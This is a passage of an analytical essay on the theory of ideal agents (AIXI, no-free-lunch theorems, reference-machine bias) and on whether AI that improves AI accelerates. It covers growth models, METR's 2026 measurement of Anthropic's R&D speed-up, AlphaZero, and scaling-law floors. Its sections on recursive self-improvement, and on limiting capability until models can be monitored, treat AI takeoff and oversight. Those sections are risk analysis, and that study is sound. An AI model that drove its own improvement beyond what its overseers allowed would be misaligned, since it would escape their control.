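The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict the idea of a best agent. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning. For example, of the 16 strings of four binary digits, two begin with 000, which are 0000 and 0001. If all 16 are equally likely, someone who has seen 000 has no reason to expect a 0 rather than a 1 next. The same is true after any other beginning, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

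The two results differ in one assumption. Wolpert and Macready's average gives every problem the same weight, while Solomonoff's weights favour simple ones. The writer Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible, but Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply when the weights are unequal. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list of environments, because any weight above zero would make the total infinite.

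Whether a best learner exists therefore depends on whether simple worlds are more likely than complex ones. The success of science suggests that the world has a lot of simple structure. But using past success to predict future success assumes that past patterns will continue, which is the circularity the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them.

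If all worlds were equally likely, though, nobody could learn anything from experience, so anyone who thinks that people learn rejects equal weights. That is a good reason to use some unequal weighting, but it doesn't show that the weights should be 2^−K.

### Does the reference machine decide the winner?

The complexity of a hypothesis depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. This matters little for prediction, because one machine can simulate another by running an interpreter. Switching machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of any hypothesis. With a 500-bit interpreter, the limit of 1,000 mistakes would rise to at most 1,500.

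AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any fixed set of instructions that a program could follow, such as "always do nothing". They construct a reference machine that puts about 99% of the weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the instructions, but gives zero reward forever once it breaks them. AIXI can then expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward from breaking the instructions, so it follows them whenever it expects more from doing so. It never finds out that the punishment isn't real, because an agent that follows the instructions sees the same things whether or not the punishment exists.

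This version of AIXI can score close to the minimum when judged with an ordinary machine, and almost any program can score close to the maximum when the machine is suitably chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

One reply is to allow only natural machines, which lack such built-in biases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests counting a machine as natural if a short program on an agreed standard machine can imitate it. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would barely change the ranking of very capable agents, but they offered no proof.

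Another reply is to change the agent by forcing AIXI to explore more than its own calculations recommend. This would expose a false threat, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists such exploration as a way to relieve the problem. But some threats are real, and an agent that tests every one will sometimes do itself permanent harm. The remaining claim is weaker than the original. Each reference machine has a highest possible score, but which agent attains it depends on the machine.

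### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It can't represent the possibility that its own hardware might break, or that another AIXI is planning against it. Every real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, so this is a serious gap in a theory of ideal agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that reason about worlds containing themselves and other agents of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues think this addresses both problems.

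### Which tasks should count?

Most computable environments are of no interest to anyone, so a high average score over all of them might seem irrelevant. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of present or future human interest. Scoring only those tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and a gentler option is to give them more weight. They concede that a specialised method, such as a large neural network, could beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually win as the set broadens, provided it has seen the same training data. They don't say how broad the set would have to be, and people might care only about a range of tasks on which a specialised system does better.

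In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring learning efficiency instead. His measure accounts for a system's initial knowledge and experience, and gives more credit for tasks unlike those it was prepared for. If one program needs a hundred games to reach a given standard and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent on his definition, as long as neither began with special knowledge of the game. Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to define intelligence only for a stated range of tasks, and proposed the human range.

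The Legg-Hutter score partly reflects learning speed, because an agent gets less reward while it is still learning. But it ignores where an agent's initial knowledge came from and how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter defended leaving out computation by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but computation matters for predicting what AI will be able to do, because a system that needs more computation than anyone can supply will never run.

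Learning efficiency also has a limit. Any learner that asks yes-or-no questions to find the right answer among 2^1000 equally likely possibilities needs at least 1,000 questions on average. A better learner can ask more informative questions, but no learner can get more than one bit from each answer. A learner needs fewer questions only if it already knows that some possibilities are more likely than others.

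### The theory as an endpoint

*From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuous scale of intelligence, with human-level AI and superintelligence at lower points. Legg and Hutter are among its fourteen authors. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They use it to give a formal meaning to the idea that systems can keep getting more intelligent over an ever wider range of tasks, without requiring an exact threshold for each level.

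They also tentatively argue that if training on large amounts of text approximates Solomonoff's predictor, then adding planning to the trained model would roughly follow AIXI's design. In that case, no known theoretical barrier would prevent today's approach from reaching superintelligence. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

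The theory doesn't supply a practical design. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. They leave open whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, and they expect it to remain difficult to predict when AI progress will level off and at what capability.

The theory also doesn't show how far people are from the maximum. Legg and Hutter thought that a person would do well in extremely simple environments, but they couldn't say how well in more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

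## 1965 to 2026: whether AI that improves AI levels off

Legg and Hutter defined the most intelligent agent possible, but didn't explain how a real machine might come close to it. The British mathematician I. J. Good had suggested a way in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

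Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term whenever AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, even if people still do almost all the work.

Good's argument shows that each machine could be better than the one before, but it doesn't show by how much. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. The machines would then keep improving forever without reaching 120.

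A reply to Good on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, describes a milder slowdown. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. The post's author finds it very plausible that designing machines has the kind of diminishing returns found in chess. The comparison is shaky, because much of the apparent slowdown in chess comes from measuring strength in Elo. Good still needed an argument about the size of the returns, which he didn't give.

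### The growth equation

Most recent models of self-improvement borrow an equation from economics. If A is a measure of AI capability, then

dA/dt = kA^r.

The left side is the rate at which A improves, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much faster a more capable system improves. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

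| r | Shape of growth | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | exponential | the same |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.7 times as long |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total is finite. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the next takes six months, the next three months, and A passes every finite level within two years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the graph of A approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He treats it as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before then.

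### What determines r

The economist Charles Jones supplied the usual starting point in 1995, in a model of how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts a given team's percentage growth in A by about a quarter.

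With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI can do the research as well as people can, and let A now stand for how efficiently it uses computation. On a fixed stock of computing power C, the amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because doubling the efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many copies. Replacing L with CA gives

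dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, and the first doubling of A takes one year, then r = 1.2. A grows a thousandfold in 5.8 years and a millionfold in 7.2, and it approaches infinity as time nears 7.7 years. If β = 0.9 instead, then r = 0.7, and A takes 30 years to grow a thousandfold and about 270 to grow a millionfold.

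Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", because it adds copies of the same researcher without making them more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Neither case ever levels off completely. As long as the equation is a simple power law, A keeps growing however low r is. A ceiling needs an extra term, and the best-known example is the logistic equation,

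dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K).

The last factor barely matters at first, but it halves the growth rate when A reaches half of K and stops growth at K. The same factor can be added to faster kinds of growth. With r = 1.2, a ceiling a million times the starting level would make almost no difference for the first six years, then flatten the curve over about the next two. With r = 0.7, diminishing returns would keep A far below that ceiling for more than two centuries. So progress could become very slow even if physics leaves a lot of room for it.

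### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Ord's main result, from August 2026, is that growth can be faster than any exponential without approaching a vertical asymptote. The simplest equation that does this is

dA/dt = A log A,

in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. A then reaches enormous values but is finite at every date. Ord thinks the equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many there are, for example because they learn a little from each other's work. The Princeton post also assumed a logarithm, but without the A in front of it, and got almost a straight line.

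A smooth equation also leaves out the time it takes to build each system. A research group has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never drops below some minimum, there can be no singularity. Suppose capability starts at 2, each system's capability is the square of its predecessor's, and every cycle takes six months. After ten years, or 20 cycles, capability is a number with more than 300,000 digits, but it is still finite. Reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many cycles, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit them all in.

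Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling also makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new chip, the process reaches this minimum after three and a half years. From then on, speeds grow only exponentially, at 16-fold a year.

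Ord thinks such minimums are very likely. Replacing the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the way developers train a model takes months. Only small changes, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, take seconds. He therefore considers it plausible that the growth rate would climb as AI shortens the cycle, settle at a much faster exponential, and finally fall as capability approaches a ceiling.

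On this account, rising growth rates are weak evidence of a coming singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach a vertical asymptote. Ord adds that this is little reassurance, because if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

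### Reasons to expect an early slowdown

Sceptics of Good's argument mostly accept that AI can help with AI research, but argue that the returns are too weak for this to matter as much as he thought. François Chollet made an early version of this case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because it produces instruments, software and methods that scientists use to do more science. The effort put into science has grown exponentially, but he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear. He also argued that a mind depends on its surroundings, tools and culture, so improving the mind alone would soon stop helping. The first argument depends on how one measures scientific progress, which has no agreed unit.

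Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors put numbers on the rising effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. People often cite this figure against an intelligence explosion, but in Jones's equation it counts in favour of one. To keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold over those decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which makes λ nearly five times as large as β. If better chips had also supplied the researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. (It would also have needed far more money for factories, which the equation leaves out.)

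For the American economy as a whole, the same authors estimated β at about 3, well above any possible value of λ. Ideas get harder to find almost everywhere, but whether a feedback loop could overcome this varies by field, so AI software needs its own estimate.

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), including the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. He argued that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement on tasks such as chess. This argument has the same weakness about units as the one in the Princeton post. He concluded that people who predict an intelligence explosion had not offered enough evidence for such a strong claim.

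In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, tried to measure the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. He estimates that it would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

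One of his pieces of evidence, which Naam recalls in his later essay, is that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If that relationship were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, which extra thinking can't increase. Extra thinking might also help researchers choose better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

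### What a million copies would add

The later essay is about swarms, which are large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. That swarms could take over research is a common idea. Amodei wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after running for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents shows how much labour OpenAI used, but that someone still has to measure what the additional agents contributed.

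He answers that more agents solve a batch of problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable. He thinks the clearest evidence on large teams fits logarithmic returns, where every tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain, or even weaker returns, though he wishes there were more data.

Suppose, for example, that the pace of research is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, and a laboratory starts with a thousand. Software a million times as efficient would let it run a billion agents, which would triple the pace. But with β = 0.4, each further 1 percent improvement would then be about 250 times as hard to find, so the loop would have slowed almost to a stop long before the software became that efficient.

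Models that predict an explosion assume that extra labour adds much more to progress. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast. That makes λ about 1.4 in Jones's equation, so researchers would have to help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. In an illustrative model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

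Naam's evidence is mainly about copies of today's models. A thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might never prove a theorem that one excellent mathematician could, and the same is presumably true of agents. But a working loop would also produce better agents, so the returns to quality would matter as well as the returns to number. Naam doubts that swarms will make the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks such a loop would need, and his argument depends more on this doubt than on the logarithm.

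### The work that AI cannot yet do

Until AI can do all of the research, people have to do the rest, and they could become the bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, calculates how severe this bottleneck would be. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

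In his model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and L human researchers do the others. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research capacity cannot exceed

R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra output on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. The bound applies when σ is between 0 and 1. At 0, a shortage on any one task limits total output, however much the other tasks produce.

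If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit with σ = 0 is 10 times human capacity, because people can leave the automated tasks and put ten times as much work into the remaining tenth. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the limit is 1/0.1² = 100 times human capacity. The extra factor of ten comes from using plentiful output from the automated tasks to replace some of the scarce output from the others. For example, a team that can run endless simulations needs fewer clever guesses.

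Reaching the last part of that capacity takes a lot of AI labour. If σ = 0.5, AI labour equal to 100 times that of the human researchers raises capacity to 55 times the human level, and 1,000 times as much labour as the human researchers raises it to 93 times.

A limit of 100 is not very restrictive. With λ = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research capacity would make progress about 16 times as fast, at least until ideas became harder to find. The limit also rises as AI improves and automates more tasks. At 99% automation it is 10,000 times human capacity, and it disappears when every task is automated. The bottleneck therefore stops the loop only if automation slows down enough.

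Automation alone isn't enough either. If AI can supply only ten times as much labour as people do, automating every task gives at most eleven times human capacity, because all the tasks share the same chips. Tadepalli shows that, with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people, a lasting acceleration requires fast progress in both the share of tasks that AI can do and how efficiently it does them.

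He expresses each as a return on research. A return of 2 for efficiency, for example, means doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency twice. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. (This return is a ratio, not the exponent r, though both have a threshold of 1.) He estimates the return for automation at 3.45, mainly from METR's time horizons, and the return for efficiency at 1.07, from other researchers' work. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for automation and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

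When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of draws led to an explosion. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that one input. If Naam's measure of the loop is on the same scale, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a return of 0.1 to 0.2, which is below Tadepalli's entire interval. Disagreement about efficiency progress could produce a gap that large.

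Tadepalli leaves out two other possible bottlenecks, the computing power needed to train new models and to run experiments. He also assumes that returns stay constant however capable AI becomes, and his equations have no minimum generation time. An explosion in his equations could therefore be a much more modest speed-up in practice.

### Measurements inside Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI already speeds up AI research. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that its evidence didn't justify that conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, because METR's own later tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated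 any of those areas.

Anthropic then announced that its staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so the gain in research must be smaller. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output in all of them (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as useful and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he was right, a company whose researchers get twice as much done may be short of chips for their experiments.

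On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic's overall pace. Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the scores of unreleased models and data on training and computing power. The work included about 15 interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to quotations in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

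Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. According to the same post, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

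METR had written that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power meant that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. The passage appears in uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than a feedback loop. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and linked it to a new kind of model, the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline period already includes much of the earlier acceleration.

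Another possibility is that a company builds an unusually large model early, which brings forward some of its future progress. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered this one of the likelier explanations for Anthropic's jump with Claude Mythos Preview, and doubted that a research feedback loop was responsible. The model costs about five times as much to use, so it may be about five times as large. METR was later confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, which counts against size as the main cause.

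METR estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A bottleneck would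 also produce large individual gains but smaller overall ones, because if people still have to do a large share of the work, making the rest 12 times as fast speeds up the whole by much less.

METR might have overstated the acceleration, because the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR might also have understated the acceleration, since some growth rates rose further just before the study ended.

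Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, and McCandlish promised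 a separate analysis of where the company stood.

### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

The study is good evidence that diminishing returns had not cancelled out AI's help by late 2026. It doesn't refute Naam or settle Tadepalli's question, because both ask whether software progress could sustain itself on a fixed amount of computing power, and Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. A single doubling of the pace is also compatible with every value of r. To distinguish an explosion from a one-time increase in pace, METR would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve.

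METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. These dates hint at Anthropic's generation time, but the training runs may have overlapped, and the dates don't show whether each model helped build the next.

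## 2016 to 2026: whether progress stops at human level

METR's study of Anthropic was about how fast AI is improving. Even fast progress could slow down near the human level, because today's models learn mostly from what people have written. In board games, though, AI progress did not stop at the level of human play.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned to predict strong amateurs' moves from about 30 million positions, and the program then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

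DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by the same method:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
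4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The cycle then starts again with a better network.

None of these steps uses games played by humans, so the program isn't limited by how well humans play. In 2018 DeepMind reported the results of 1,000 chess games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

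The method depends on being able to simulate the consequences of any action exactly and on getting an indisputable final result. Board games provide both, but most work doesn't.

### The ceiling of a game and the ceiling of a player

A player can stop improving because of its own limits or because the game leaves no room to improve. Checkers is a clear case of the second. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and their computers worked on the proof, with interruptions, for 18 years. Their program Chinook now can't lose from the normal starting position, so even a superintelligence could at best draw with it.

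People had already come close to that ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years, so a perfect program could beat him only rarely. How far AI can exceed people at a task therefore depends partly on how close people already are to the best possible performance.

Nobody has solved chess, but strong players draw more often than weak ones, which suggests that perfect play leads to a draw. All 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship match were draws. Matches between top engines often start from unbalanced positions, because otherwise nearly every game would end in a draw.

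Draws limit how large a rating lead a better player can get. If an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the other 2%, the perfect opponent would score 51%, which is a lead of only 7 points by the Elo formula. The historical trend would predict a gain of 8,000 points from 33 more orders of magnitude of computation, but a gain that large could not show up in games against such an engine.

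Most tasks that people care about have no known equivalent of perfect play. But a test with a maximum score has a ceiling for the same reason checkers does, and a model that reaches it may still be improving even though its score can't rise.

### The constant in the scaling law

Researchers measure language models by how well they predict text, since there is no game to win or lose. At each position in the text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

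In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which people now call the Chinchilla scaling law after a model in the paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

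The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 (before rounding the parts).

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the loss would be

1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 1.81.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the larger model would need 100 times as much computation. This would halve the part of the loss above E but reduce the total by only about 6%. The loss would never fall below E, which is 1.69, however large the model and its training data became.

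That figure is less certain than it looks. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. They also argued that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Their own fit changes all five constants:

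| Fit | Constant E | Loss of Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the parameters and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, slightly below the new estimate of the lowest possible loss, 1.817. So even two fits to nearly the same experiments give different estimates of this minimum.

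### What the floor measures

E is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, much like the floor on forecasting scores. Even a perfect predictor can't be sure which word follows "My sister's name is". The floor depends on the text, and is high for a book of random digits but almost zero for a multiplication table.

A model near this floor wouldn't have to be near the human level. Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417" by multiplying the two primes, but to predict what follows the equals sign, a model that hasn't memorised the line has to find the factors, which is much harder.

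The loss is also an average, and tokens that need difficult reasoning are rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 completes a hard step in a proof, and a new model gives the right token a probability of 99% instead of 1%. The model now completes such steps almost always instead of almost never, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005.

Prediction does favour human-level work in one way, because an accurate continuation of a weak mathematician's proof should also be weak. Getting a model's best work therefore takes further training and instructions. Genewein and colleagues accept that scaling up prediction alone won't be enough for human-level AI, but developers have already added much to it, including long reasoning before an answer, tools, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

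### OpenAI's prediction scores

AI companies usually keep the losses of their leading models secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gave them as log-perplexity per token, which is another name for the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that the models had not trained on.

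| Model | Log-perplexity per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | new results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | about 0.68 to 0.7 | further major capabilities, as yet unknown |

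If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for this measure, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76 is equivalent to 2.1 tokens, and 0.69 would be equivalent to 2.0. These scores are lower than Chinchilla's mostly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

The fall was very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI automating the work.

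The period of flat loss is good evidence that the loss doesn't limit ability. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming, mainly because they learned to reason at length before answering. Pachocki notes that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

The shape of the curve is open to some doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the plot may not correct for the change. If the new tokens were 10% longer, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 1.0 per token instead of 0.91. That could have hidden some real progress before GPT-5.2, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 if the later models all used the same tokenizer. Ord suspects that the shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because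 the test data are limited.

Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore compare their models this way, but only if one lets the other use its private test data.

OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of GPT-4's avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects the score to fall more slowly near the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger jump in intelligence. This is plausible because the hard tokens are so rare, but he gives no measurement of it. He also says nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score, so the curve is a weak basis for predicting what a model at 0.69 could do.

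Pachocki proposed that developers use the score to set a deliberate limit. They would agree not to go below some value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as a possible bottleneck, but expect that competition between companies and countries could override it. A limit on the score would also still allow gains from longer reasoning, which doesn't change the score.

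### Running out of text

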